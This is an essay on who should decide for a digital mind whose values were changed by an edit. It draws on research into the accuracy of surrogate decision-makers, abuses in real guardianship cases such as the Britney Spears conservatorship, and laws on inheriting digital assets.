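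It is hard to predict what another person would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a 2006 review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, most involving life-saving care, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of responses, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment preferences beforehand didn't make predictions more accurate.

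The studies of dementia scenarios listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* give a similar figure, a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. More encouragingly, one of them, a 1994 study of 50 pairs, linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. The study was small, though, and families who discuss such things may understand each other better anyway.

Even a high score can mean little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered a stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "treat" would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

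$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.960-0.951}{1-0.951} \approx 0.18$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often patients and surrogates chose the drug. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same problem could arise with Mara's custodian. If most backups would approve of their edits, a custodian who always predicted approval would usually be right but would miss every edit that a backup would reject.

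Surrogates may also put their own opinions ahead of the patient's. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,965 people considered descriptions of seriously ill older adults. When the patient had asked for life-sustaining treatment in an advance directive, participants recommended it for 66% of patients without dementia but only 41% of those with dementia. They may have thought life with dementia was less worth prolonging, whatever the patient had written. Someone who thinks little of a quiet life could treat the edited Mara's wishes the same way.

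Software can already match human surrogates on some of these questions. Shalowitz and colleagues tested the crude rule that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right 78.5% of the time, against 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners.

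In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to go further and train a language model on a patient's own writings and records. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if those records show what the patient wanted, people can read them directly. If they don't, the model's output is at best a guess based on what similar people want, presented as the patient's own view.

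Some surrogates don't want to follow predictions of what a patient would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of software that makes these predictions. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests, so a more accurate prediction would not help them.

### Asking the backup

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient can't confirm it and may die or recover with different views. Unlike a hospital, Mara's custodian can restore the earlier Mara from storage and ask her.

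Bostrom and Shulman suggested giving saved states a veto over later changes. They would let the saved states see the effects first, but they don't describe a procedure for this. Hanson's sealed safe, which releases only one bit, could provide one. In his scenario, an em can use the safe to show another em that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know." The edited Mara could make that claim to her earlier self.

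Combining the two ideas gives the following procedure:

1. The holders fix one question, one body of evidence and a time limit.
2. A sealed machine loads the backup, the evidence and, if the edited Mara agrees, a copy of her. It has no connection to the outside.
3. The backup wakes and learns the date, why she is there and what will happen to her afterwards.
4. She studies the evidence and questions the edited copy.
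5. She answers yes or no. The machine releases her answer and a signed count of how often it has run the file.

The safe would protect the edited Mara's private memories but hide the backup's reasons. The recording Mara's rules require could stay encrypted unless a court needed it to investigate suspected tampering. Her advocate would have to be a digital mind too, or have some other way to attend without carrying secrets out.

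Asking the backup "Is this the change you meant to make?" is better than asking "Do you want to be restored?", which invites her to choose her own survival. The Mara in storage had decided to go through with the edit, so she can say whether the result resembles what she expected. If she is in doubt, she should answer yes, because only a clear no gives the custodian a reason to investigate.

The holders also need to limit how many questions anyone can ask. Each answer reveals very little, but 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million. A corrupt custodian could extract a password this way through consultations that each looked harmless.

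### Who chooses the evidence

Mara's former partner might show the backup her abandoned projects and the friends she no longer sees, while the edited Mara might show it two years of good mornings. Even if every item is genuine, either selection could decide the backup's answer.

Each side should therefore submit evidence, and the backup should be able to search a full archive of the two years. The archive has to be loaded before the machine closes, because the backup can't request anything missing afterward. Testimony from witnesses who see the edited Mara regularly should get more weight than testimony from those who don't. In *Kowalski*, about 16 medical witnesses had treated Sharon, while the three witnesses against Thompson had visited Sharon infrequently in recent years.

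At human speed, an hour is too short for the backup to understand two years of someone's life. At 1,000 times that speed, the hour would give her nearly six weeks. A longer consultation produces a better-informed answer, but it also gives the backup more experiences of her own, so she gradually becomes someone other than the Mara who made the deposit.

### What happens to the consulted copy

The procedure leaves the custodian with a copy who has just spent six weeks thinking about her own future. Whether anyone may delete her is part of the wider question of deletion, but what she expects to happen to her also affects her answer. If she believes she will be deleted if she approves the edit and kept alive if she rejects it, the custodian has given her a reason to reject it whatever its merits.

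The custodian could reduce the edited Mara's incentive to give a particular answer by treating her the same way whatever she says. For example, it might tell her at the start that it will pause her and keep her file either way. She would still know that rejecting the edit might lead someone to run the original backup, which she may regard as herself. Mara could also agree to the arrangement before her edit, although a copy who wakes up inside the machine may feel differently about it.

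### Shopping for an answer

A party who dislikes the backup's answer could run her again from the same saved state. An exact repeat on predictable hardware would give the same answer, so they would change the order of the evidence or the tone of the introduction to get a different one.

Suppose the backup has a 30% chance of rejecting the edit each time someone presents it differently, and the results are independent. As with repeated interrogations, someone who tries 11 presentations has a 98% chance of getting at least one rejection to report.

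If the holders instead commit in advance to 11 presentations in random order and follow the majority, they will get a rejection only about 8% of the time. They would learn more from the full count than from the majority result, because 11 rejections would be much stronger evidence than six. But they would also have to decide what to do with 11 copies.

The machine's signed count would reveal repeated official consultations, but not a thief who rehearsed on a stolen copy, found the most persuasive presentation and then used it in the one official run. Random ordering helps here too, since the thief couldn't control the order in which the backup saw the evidence.

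### Why the verdict need not bind

Suppose the backup says this is not the change she meant to make. The custodian has learned something important, but the backup is judging a life she has never lived, by values the edited Mara no longer holds. The backup's preferences may also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. Mara might have grown tired of her ambition by now even without the edit.

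Her interest in running again makes a rejection weaker evidence than an approval. Suppose the holders think there is a 20% chance that the edit was a mistake. They expect the backup to reject a mistaken edit 90% of the time, and a good one 40% of the time. After a rejection, the chance of a mistake is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{(0.2 \times 0.9)+(0.8 \times 0.4)} = 36\%.$$

After an approval, the chance that the edit is bad falls to 4%. On these invented figures, an approval would nearly settle whether the edit is good. A rejection would still leave the edit more likely good than bad, so it would justify a careful examination but not stopping a mind who is well and wants to continue.

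A veto is easier to defend before an edit becomes permanent. Mara could have tried the change on a copy for a month, then judged the result with her ambition intact before deciding whether to go ahead. Saved states could also have a veto over further edits, which would let the edited Mara keep the life she has while protecting her from drifting further in small steps. Neither arrangement requires the custodian to end anyone against her will, although the trial copy would need a future of her own.

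For Mara as she is now, the custodian should begin by helping her make her own decision. If she still wants to stay as she is, the custodian could consult her earlier self to find out whether that self would be alarmed. If the earlier self rejects who Mara has become, the case would go to an independent examiner. The custodian should decide by Mara's best interests only if the examiner finds that she has lost abilities as well as ambition.

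### What evidence would favour each standard

This order is a judgment made without any experience of edited minds, and evidence could change it. The best-interests standard would look stronger if assessors who disagreed about the value of ambition still gave the same edited minds similar scores. If assessors who admire ambition consistently scored those minds lower, the scores would mostly reflect the assessors' own values.

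Substituted judgment would gain support if backups gave the same answer however the custodian arranged the evidence. Custodians could also write down a prediction before each consultation and compare it with the backup's answer. If their predictions were almost always right, including about the rare rejections, custodians would seldom need to wake a backup.

The case for supported decision-making would look stronger if some edited minds changed their view after seeing the records and talking to friends of their earlier selves. It would look weaker if backups rejected many edits that the edited minds still defended after getting good support. Even then, the backups might be wrong, because they could be applying values that the edited minds had good reason to give up.

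If engineers could switch a motive such as ambition on and off without disturbing memory, volunteers who had lived with and without it could help settle whose judgment to follow. A random half would finish the trial with their ambition and the rest without it. If most of both groups preferred the same life, custodians would have good evidence about which one to protect. If each group preferred the life it had ended up in, a mind's answer would mainly depend on which version the custodian asked.

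## How often people with power over others abuse it

An examiner judging Mara's best interests could be honest, careless or loyal to whoever is paying. Nobody has held this kind of power over a digital mind, but courts regularly give people power over human adults. By one common estimate, 1.3 million Americans live under a guardianship or conservatorship. Journalists and government investigators have documented many abuses of these arrangements, though nobody knows what share of cases involve abuse.

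### From petition to termination

A guardianship case begins when someone, often a relative or a hospital, petitions a court, claiming that an adult can't manage their own life or money. The court notifies the person and may send an investigator or ask for a medical report. A judge then decides whether the person lacks capacity, and most states require clear and convincing evidence. In an emergency, the judge can appoint a temporary guardian before fully examining the evidence.

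The guardian may be a relative, a public agency or a professional paid from the money of the person under guardianship, whom older legal language calls the ward. Many states call whoever manages the money a conservator, while California also uses that word for someone who controls an adult's personal life. Anyone managing the money must list the ward's property and file regular accounts, which the court is supposed to check. The guardianship usually lasts until the ward dies or a judge ends it. A ward who wants it ended generally has to petition the same court with evidence of having regained capacity.

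Mara's former partner has in effect filed a petition, and the dispute over whether she can still judge her edit is about capacity. But a ward can keep objecting to a bad guardianship, sometimes for years, until somebody listens, while the edited Mara could not object once a custodian had replaced her.

### Britney Spears, 2008 to 2021

In January 2008 the singer Britney Spears, then 26, refused to hand over her younger son at the end of a custody visit. Hospitals held her twice that month for psychiatric evaluation. On 1 February, a Los Angeles court commissioner granted her father, Jamie Spears, a temporary conservatorship, reportedly after ten minutes. He took charge of her personal life and shared control of her money with a lawyer, Andrew Wallet. The order was meant to last a few days, but the court extended it and made it permanent in October.

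While still in hospital, Spears contacted a lawyer of her own. The court decided that she lacked the capacity to hire him and appointed Samuel Ingham to represent her. Two more lawyers tried and failed to represent her over the next year. She needed a lawyer to challenge the finding that she lacked capacity, but that finding prevented her from choosing one.

She soon went back to work, touring, judging a television talent show under a $15 million deal, and performing in Las Vegas for four years. This gave the court a strong reason to review the conservatorship, though it didn't prove that she could manage her own affairs, since someone can perform brilliantly and still be easy to exploit. Her work also gave the people around her a financial reason to keep the conservatorship in place. In 2018 Wallet asked for $426,000 a year, predicted several lucrative years ahead, and called the conservatorship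 a "hybrid business model".

Britney Spears's estate paid nearly everyone involved in her conservatorship. About 17 lawyers and law firms billed at least $2.7 million in the first 11 months, according to ABA Journal's *Britney Spears Legal Bills Top $2.7M Under Dad's Conservatorship*. FOX 7 Austin's *Britney Spears' dad requests pop star to pay nearly $2 million* reports that her father told the court he could draw $16,000 a month plus $2,000 for an office. The court also let him take 1.5% of the gross revenue from her Las Vegas shows. Fox Business' *Who is on Britney Spears' payroll?* cites a Forbes estimate that he had earned at least $5 million before tax.

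Britney Spears' father also wanted her estate to cover his legal costs, which included nearly $900,000 for opposing her in court and in public, according to Yahoo Entertainment's *Britney Spears conservatorship*. Her mother, who had supported his removal, later asked Spears for $663,000 in legal fees, according to CBS News' *Britney Spears files objection to paying $663,000 of her mother's legal fees*.

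Britney Spears first spoke about her conservatorship in open court on 23 June 2021 (Dalton, 2021, *Britney Spears asks judge to free her from conservatorship*). In a statement lasting a little over 20 minutes (Mossburg, CNN, *Read the full transcript of Britney Spears' court hearing statement*), she said her managers had threatened to sue if she didn't tour in 2018. She said that when she refused one dance move in rehearsals for a new show, they told her therapist she was uncooperative and wasn't taking her medication, and that the therapist put her on lithium after she turned down the show. She also said that her father had approved a stay in a facility that cost her $60,000 a month, and that her team wouldn't let her see a doctor to have a contraceptive device removed.

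Spears admitted that she had lied when she told the world she was happy. Her earlier reassurances were weak evidence because the people she might have complained about controlled her money and her movements. The edited Mara's contentment deserves more weight because she runs her own life. A restored Mara who depended on her custodian for hardware would be in a position much closer to Spears's.

On 14 July, Judge Brenda Penny let Spears choose her own lawyer, the former federal prosecutor Mathew Rosengart. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Britney Spears' dad said he will exit conservatorship, but not yet* (2021) reports that her father agreed in August to step down later but maintained there were no grounds for removing him. In September he asked the court to end the conservatorship. The judge suspended him on 29 September and replaced him with an accountant. She ended the conservatorship on 12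 November without ordering another mental evaluation.

Many of the worst allegations never reached a trial. A former employee of a security firm claimed that the firm had monitored Spears's phone, including her conversations with her lawyer, and recorded her in her bedroom. Rosengart alleged that her father had paid himself $6.3 million (BuzzFeed News, *Britney Spears's Lawyer Claimed Jamie Spears Paid Himself "$6.3 Million"*). Her father insisted that he had acted in her best interests. He and Spears settled in April 2024 without disclosing the terms (NBC Miami, *Britney and Jamie Spears settle legal dispute over conservatorship*). The settlement avoided a hearing on his alleged financial misconduct (Saad, *Britney Spears ends protracted battle with her father over conservatorship legal fees*).

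Some people close to her think the conservatorship helped, at least at first. Her former husband said he believed it had saved her life, and a former fiancé said she had needed it when they were together. The fiancé had served as one of her conservators, so he was partly defending himself. Both men may be right that she needed it in 2008, but that would not justify still having it in place in 2021.

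### Wendy Williams and Michael Oher

The case of Wendy Williams, a former American talk-show host, is a reason not to assume that every ward who objects is in the same position as Spears. The Daily Beast's *Wendy Williams Makes Desperate Plea During Rare Sighting* reports that her bank told a New York court she was incapacitated and a victim of financial exploitation, and that a guardianship over her money followed in May 2022. Doctors later diagnosed frontotemporal dementia, which changes behaviour, personality and language. Her lawyer, Joe Tacopina, says a specialist disagreed. OK! Magazine's *Wendy Williams Makes Rare Outing Amid Guardianship Drama and Health Woes* (2026) says a second evaluation in 2025 reportedly reached the same diagnosis as the first.

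Williams's guardian also sued over a documentary about her, in a dispute about whether Williams could consent to the filming. The guardian and the broadcaster settled in July 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Wendy Williams' Guardian Settles Legal Battle Over Documentary*). That November, Williams was still under guardianship and in a care facility. Tacopina said the court had cancelled a 6 November conference without setting a new date, and that the guardian would not let Williams spend Thanksgiving with her family in Miami (EURweb's *NewsBits*).

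Ending the guardianship could leave a seriously ill woman open to exploitation if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, she has lost control of her life for more than four years. Better medical evidence could help settle whether the diagnosis is right. An examiner could compare the edited Mara with her backup and find exactly what had changed, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the change was bad for her.

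In 2004 a Tennessee court made Sean and Leigh Anne Tuohy the conservators of Michael Oher, the American football player whose youth inspired the film *The Blind Side*. Oher, whom the couple had taken in, was 18 and had no disability. In 2023 he asked the court to end the arrangement, alleging that he had believed it was a form of adoption and that the Tuohys had profited from his name. They denied exploiting him. The judge ended the conservatorship that September and said that in 43 years she had never seen one for someone without a disability. The order had lasted 19 years with no apparent medical basis because nobody had to justify it again. The dispute over money continued.

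### What investigators found in ordinary cases

Most wards' cases get little public attention. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times published a review of more than 2,400 cases that California's professional conservators had handled since 1997. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, reports that courts had entrusted more than 500 older people to these conservators without their consent, at hearings that lasted minutes. One conservator withheld a disabled man's food allowance, so he lived on handouts from a church. Another moved a woman of 95 to a care home and refused for a month to tell her daughter where she was. In most cases the courts' own files contained the evidence.

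In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had failed to screen the guardians adequately in six of the cases and had failed to supervise them in 12. Investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under false identities, including one with a dead person's Social Security number, and succeeded in all four.

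ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2024 that New York courts did little to check on guardians, some of whom gave poor care or exploited their wards. The state's attorney general opened an investigation, and the courts appointed a special counsel to make reforms. In 2026 legislators introduced the Good Guardianship Act, which would spend $15 million a year on nonprofit guardians for people with no money and no relative or friend to help. At the time, Governor Kathy Hochul had not said whether she supported it, and her budget included no money for guardianship.

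In 2026, the newsroom CalMatters found that a professional conservator in Ventura County, California, had paid her husband's health care business $2.7 million of her elderly clients' money. A judge had approved every payment, and the state's licensing bureau reported no action against her over the conflict of interest, according to Piedmont Exedra's *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company*. A judge, possibly the same one, has since started to unwind the arrangement.

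CalMatters' *'A false front'* describes a fiduciary who drew complaints within months of getting her licence in 2011. The licensing bureau closed one complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. Police later arrested her on charges of stealing $2.5 million from clients, but she kept control of one man's finances for nearly ten more months, and he eventually became homeless.

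### Why nobody knows the rate

These investigations show that serious abuse happens and that courts can miss it for years. They don't show how common it is, because investigators look for bad cases. The Los Angeles Times came closest to a systematic count, but it covered only professional conservators. It found more than 500 people who had not consented to a conservator, but some of those cases may not have been abuse, since someone with advanced dementia may need a conservator and be unable to agree to one.

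Court records are too poor to supply the missing figures. California Courts planned a report on conservatorships that would take its caseload figures, including how many petitions judges had granted and denied, from as few as three sample courts. Because the state has to estimate even these totals, it can't say how many petitions judges wrongly grant.

Even a good count of known abuses would leave most of the uncertainty in place. If $o$ is the share of all cases in which someone uncovers abuse, and $d$ is the share of abusive cases that someone uncovers, the true rate is

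$$r = \frac{o}{d}.$$

Suppose investigators uncover abuse in 0.5% of cases. If they catch half of all abusers, the true rate is 1%, but if they catch one in twenty, it is 10%. Investigators can narrow this range by choosing cases at random and examining each one closely.

The harm also has to be weighed against the good that guardians do, which seldom makes the news. ABC10's *The Price of Care* found that conservators control just under $13 billion in California with little state oversight, but it acknowledged that many conservatorships help people who need them. By its own estimate, New York's Guardianship Project saved the public health insurer Medicaid about $2.5 million in 2010 while caring for 111 clients, partly by keeping people out of institutions. ProPublica's reporting offers less direct but perhaps better evidence, because reformers who knew about the abuses still wanted more guardians.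 Roughly 30,000 New Yorkers need a guardian, and some have nobody to pay their rent or arrange their medical care.

### Who pays for the argument

A guardian who uses a ward's money to oppose the ward's petition has little to lose by fighting it. At $16,000 a month, a six-month delay would have earned Jamie Spears $96,000. He may have had better motives, but a court shouldn't have to guess what a guardian's motives are.

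The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a 2017 model law for American states, limits this incentive. When a ward tries to end or change the arrangement, the court may pay the guardian for opposing it only as far as the opposition was reasonably necessary to protect the ward. Maine and Washington were the first states to adopt the Act. There is little evidence yet on whether this rule shortens disputes. It also relies on judges to question the bills, and a judge let the Ventura County payments through.

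### When an objection counts as a symptom

Once a court has found that someone lacks capacity, other people can read almost anything the ward does as support for the guardianship, taking cooperation as evidence that it works and objections as evidence that it is needed. Britney Spears said that after she refused a dance move, she was reported for bad behaviour and then her medication was changed. When she accused her father of abuse, he attributed the accusations to mental illness.

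The 2017 Act's remedy is independent counsel, whose job is to find out what the client wants and argue for it. Many appointed lawyers have instead argued for what they thought was good for the client. California changed its law in 2021 to help people choose their own lawyers.

Britney Spears's conservatorship ended within four months of her choosing her own lawyer, after more than 13 years without that choice. The new lawyer may have helped, but her testimony and the public outcry came at about the same time, and Samuel Ingham, her court-appointed lawyer, had already asked the court to remove her father. Wendy Williams has a combative lawyer and remains under guardianship. A lawyer ensures that someone presents the person's objection, which is worthwhile even if it rarely changes the result.

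The court also needs medical evidence from someone the petitioner didn't choose. CalMatters' *California Lawmaker Told Court Her Mom Had Dementia in Family Property Battle* reports a case in which doctors contradicted the daughter's claim. A judge who heard only from the daughter might have believed her.

### Orders that outlast their reasons

A guardianship can be much harder to end than to start because the burden of proof shifts from the petitioner to the ward. Suppose the evidence about a woman's capacity is evenly balanced. If she is free, she stays free because the petitioner can't prove that she lacks capacity. But if she is already a ward and has to prove that she has regained it, she remains a ward.

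Under the 2017 Act, once a ward presents enough evidence to support ending the guardianship, the court must end it unless someone proves that the original grounds still exist. This corrects the imbalance, but only for wards who can get a petition before a judge.

An expiry date would help the rest. In Germany, courts must reconsider an adult guardianship within seven years, and within two if they first imposed it against the person's declared will. Good evidence that such dates prevent abuse is hard to find, and they can fail. In the Spears case, the first orders were temporary, but the court kept extending them. An expiry date protects a ward only if the guardian must prove the case again with new evidence or lose power. The drawback is that someone with incurable dementia would go through repeated hearings with a predictable result.

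### Who checks the guardian

California created its licensing bureau in response to the Los Angeles Times investigation. Two decades later, CalMatters' *Broken Trusts* found that the bureau had failed to stop conflicts of interest that its own code prohibits. Licensing may keep out some unsuitable people, but it does little to prevent abuse by licensed fiduciaries whom nobody inspects.

Routine audits are more promising. Minnesota has conservators file their accounts online, where a central team of auditors can review them. Auditors who see thousands of accounts in the same format can notice an unusual payment more easily than a judge with one paper file. The 2017 Act also lets a court name relatives or friends who must be notified of important changes, so someone outside the arrangement can object. Neither measure helps much if the court ignores the resulting reports or objections, as happened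 with the evidence already in California's files.

### What digital records could add

A custodian of digital minds could keep far better records than a probate court. Each time someone copied, consulted or ran a backup, the machine could add an entry to a log and calculate a fingerprint from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, or fingerprint, that is practically impossible to forge. Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. If the custodian published the latest fingerprint each day, an auditor could detect any later rewriting of the log. A regulator could also collect data on every restoration request, including who made it and how it ended, without relying on three sample courts.

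The log would not show a copy that the custodian ran on an unlisted machine. Someone may notice when a human ward disappears, but nobody would miss a secret second copy of Mara. Spears managed to phone the police the day before she testified, but a hidden copy could call only the people the custodian allowed. The custodian could also read the copy's thoughts while she prepared a complaint, which would be worse than the phone monitoring alleged in the Spears case.

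If a custodian misused a backup and faked the log, the log would make matters worse by reassuring people. Auditors would have to compare it with things that are harder to fake, such as electricity use and the number of processors on the premises. They should also visit without warning. They could still miss a copy that the custodian had sent to another country.

### Rules for Mara's custodian

Mara's ambition makes her worth more to other people, as Spears's talent did. A custodian who would take 1.5% of the ambitious Mara's earnings after restoring her would have a reason to decide that the quiet Mara was unwell. No custodian, examiner or petitioner should receive a share of what a restored mind earns. Mara's former partner should also have to declare any debt, shared business or other way they might benefit from her return.

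The edited Mara should choose her own lawyer, even while others dispute her judgment, and her refusal to be restored should never count as evidence that she needs restoring. The fund that maintains the backup could pay a fixed amount for her lawyer and for an independent examiner, but not for the partner's case or the custodian's efforts to keep a fee.

Any restriction on Mara during an examination should expire after a short period of her subjective time. To renew it, the custodian would have to produce evidence gathered since the last order. An emergency might justify stopping her from making further edits for a week, but it should not justify a "temporary" replacement by a restored version, because that version would then be the one asking the court to let her stay.

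How rare abuse must be depends on what custody achieves. Suppose a custodian's power to replace minds rescues a share $m$ of them from mistaken edits, with a benefit $B$ each time, and wrongs a share $a$, with a harm $H$ each time. The power does more good than harm if

$$mB > aH.$$

If the power to replace a mind against its will rescues 2% of minds, and a wrongful replacement is five times as bad as a rescue is good, fewer than 0.4% of minds can be wrongfully replaced for the power to do more good than harm. To be 95% confident that abuse is below that rate, auditors would need to examine about 750 randomly chosen cases and find no abuse, assuming they never miss any. No guardianship system has produced evidence that strong. Until custodians of minds can produce it, Mara's custodian should be allowed to keep her backup and arrange an examination, but not to replace her against her will.

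## Who gains access when the mind is incapacitated or gone

Mara can object to a restoration only while she is running. Suppose that a year after the edit, before she has asked anyone to delete anything, a hardware fault corrupts her running copy. Her machine still sends routine status messages but answers every question with gibberish. The pre-edit backup is the only intact copy. In this version of the example, her instruction covers only regret, so her custodian doesn't know what she would want now.

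The closest existing law covers the online accounts of people who have died or lost capacity. Legislators wrote it for emails and photographs, so it applies to a digital mind only by analogy.

### Whose instruction comes first

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), or RUFADAA, is a model law for American states. It covers executors, agents acting under a power of attorney, conservators and trustees. Friends and relatives who have none of these roles gain no rights under it, so it would not help Mara's former partner. *(When) Will Massachusetts and Oklahoma Join the Growing List of RUFADAA States?* (Barlow, 2021) listed those two states and Louisiana as apparently the only ones that had not adopted the act. Mondaq's *Estate Planning For Digital Assets Nine Years After RUFADAA* reports that almost every state had adopted it by April 2026.

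When a user has left conflicting instructions, the act ranks them. A setting in the provider's "online tool", such as Apple's Legacy Contact, comes first, as long as the user can change it at any time. A will, trust, power of attorney or other record comes next, followed by the provider's terms of service. If those terms don't cover the question, the act's default rules apply.

The commission put the online tool first because it gives the clearest evidence of what someone wanted for a particular account. But if Mara's custodian offered such a tool, the edited Mara could use it to overrule the deed her earlier self wrote to bind her, which would defeat the purpose of a backup meant to check the edit. She should still be able to decide what happens after an accident, so she needs a setting for accidents that she can change at any time and a separate one for the edit that she can't change.

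The custodian also needs a way to tell that something has happened to her. Google's Inactive Account Manager takes effect when nobody has logged in for a set period, and Mondaq points out that anyone else using the password could keep resetting the clock. The status messages from Mara's broken machine would reset it too. But a healthy mind that paused itself for a year to save money would look dead. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, wants platforms to adopt verifiable processes for death and incapacity, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation proposes digital estate standards framework*. For a digital mind, that could mean having an engineer examine it before anyone judges from its activity or silence whether it is alive.

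### Messages, catalogues and minds

RUFADAA treats what a message says, its content, differently from a catalogue of who wrote to whom and when. The rules also depend on who is asking. Mondaq summarises Ohio's version:

| Who is asking | Content of messages | Catalogue and other digital assets |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | Only if the user consented or a court orders it | Yes, by default |
| Agent under a power of attorney | Only if the document expressly allows it | Yes under a general power; a limited power must mention them |
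| Trustee who did not open the account | Only if the trust document shows consent | Yes, unless the trust or a court directs otherwise |
| Guardian | No | Only if a court allows it after a hearing |

A trustee who opened the account has full access. Guardians get the least access because the person they represent is still alive. Mara is more like that person than like someone who has died, because she may come back and learn who has been reading her letters.

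New York courts have applied these categories to accounts that mix messages with other data. They let executors see a contact list, a calendar and photographs, but refused access to a full iCloud backup, which included text messages and voicemail, when no will explicitly authorized it.

Read literally, RUFADAA would protect Mara's email better than her backup. Its extra protection for "content" covers only messages that a user has sent or received. If her backup counts as a digital asset at all, it belongs with the other assets, which a custodian must disclose to an executor by default. The custodian may do this by supplying a copy. That is harmless enough with a photograph, but a copy of the backup would give the executor Mara's entire mind. A judge could follow the New York cases and refuse disclosure because the backup contains every message Mara remembers, but a law written for digital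 minds should not leave that decision to a judge.

The act's official comments add that having access to a record does not mean owning it. An executor who can read a bank's online records gains no new right to move the money. Under the same distinction, someone could check that Mara's backup is intact without owning it or having any say in whether she runs.

### Two families and their dead relatives' accounts

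*Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017) arose in Massachusetts, which had not adopted RUFADAA. John Ajemian died in a cycling accident in 2006 without a will, and his brother and sister, as his personal representatives, asked Yahoo for his emails. Yahoo argued that a federal privacy statute forbade it to hand them over. The state's highest court held that the representatives could give the consent the statute requires on their brother's behalf. But the statute only permits disclosure, so the court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Yahoo's terms of service allowed it to refuse.

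In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a dead 15-year-old girl's contract with Facebook had passed to her parents as her heirs. An underground train had hit her in Berlin, and her parents hoped her Facebook messages would show whether she had killed herself. Facebook had turned her account into a memorial page, which locked them out. Deutsche Telekom's *How to organize your digital estate* explains that, because of this ruling, digital data passes to heirs like the rest of an estate. Since December 2021, German law has also made clear that a telecoms provider does not breach telecommunications secrecy when an heir exercises a dead user's rights.

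The parents went back to court after Facebook gave them a USB stick holding a PDF of about 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court ruled that they must be able to look around the account and read messages as their daughter could, but that they had no right to use it actively, such as by writing new messages as her.

If courts treated Mara's backup like John Ajemian's email, her representative could consent to someone reading it, but the custodian might still refuse under its contract. The German approach would make her heirs the custodian's customers, so they might be able to cancel the storage contract. They would also keep her savings if she never returned, so the contract should not let anyone who would inherit from her cancel it.

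### Whether a backup can be inherited

The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim such as a debt, but it leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. Mondaq's *Understanding Your Loved One's Digital Legacy* says that heirs can inherit cryptocurrency, whose status as property the act put beyond doubt, but that many online accounts are only personal licences that end when the user dies. In 2026 the Court of Appeal held in a criminal case that coins earned in an online game were property that someone could steal, though the same reasoning may not apply to inheritance.

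Mara would benefit if the law treated copying her backup without permission as theft. But if the file were ordinary property, she could leave it to someone in her will, and without a will it would go to her next of kin.

The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, has proposed rules for digital remains. According to its *ELI Approves Groundbreaking Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* (2026), the rules let heirs inherit digital assets with economic value, but provide only a right of access to remains closely tied to a dead person's identity, privacy and dignity. They also address AI representations of the dead. The institute's *ELI Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* says the rules would override a provider's contract with the person who died if legislators adopted them.

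A backup would fall into both categories, since the skills an employer would pay for are in the same file as Mara's memories of childhood. For mixed cases, the rules require steps to protect privacy and carry out the dead person's wishes before any transfer. This suits a mind better than ordinary inheritance, as long as a right of access never includes a right to run her. But the custodian still has no answer when she has expressed no wish. At the European Law Institute's *Panel 4* (2025), a discussion of the draft, Danguolė Bublienė, the president of Lithuania's Supreme Court, stressed that the rules rely on people making their wishes clear.

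### Reading her memories and speaking as her

Companies already use dead people's records to produce new speech in their names. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) distinguishes permission to create such a representation from authority over what happens to it later. Michael Bommer, who was terminally ill, worked with a company called Eternos to make an interactive version of himself, and recorded 300 phrases so that software could imitate his voice. He authorised its creation, but that did not settle what should happen if the company changed its model, or whether his wife would want to use it. A German newspaper reported that she would own it and could decide whether to delete it.

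Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that Joshua Barbeau had such permission when he used old messages to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira. He knew her well enough to judge whether the replies sounded like her, but that did not give him permission to speak for her. In 2024 strangers circulated a synthetic video of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the video to be removed.

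Shi and DiFranzo also examined the public documents of 93 products, including memorial sites, chatbots and services for dead pets. For 53 of them, the only evidence of permission from the person or animal represented was the customer's assertion. Only 11 described a clear process for reporting impersonation or requesting a takedown. One researcher did most of the coding. The companies may have private safeguards, but a relative who isn't a customer would find little information about how to object.

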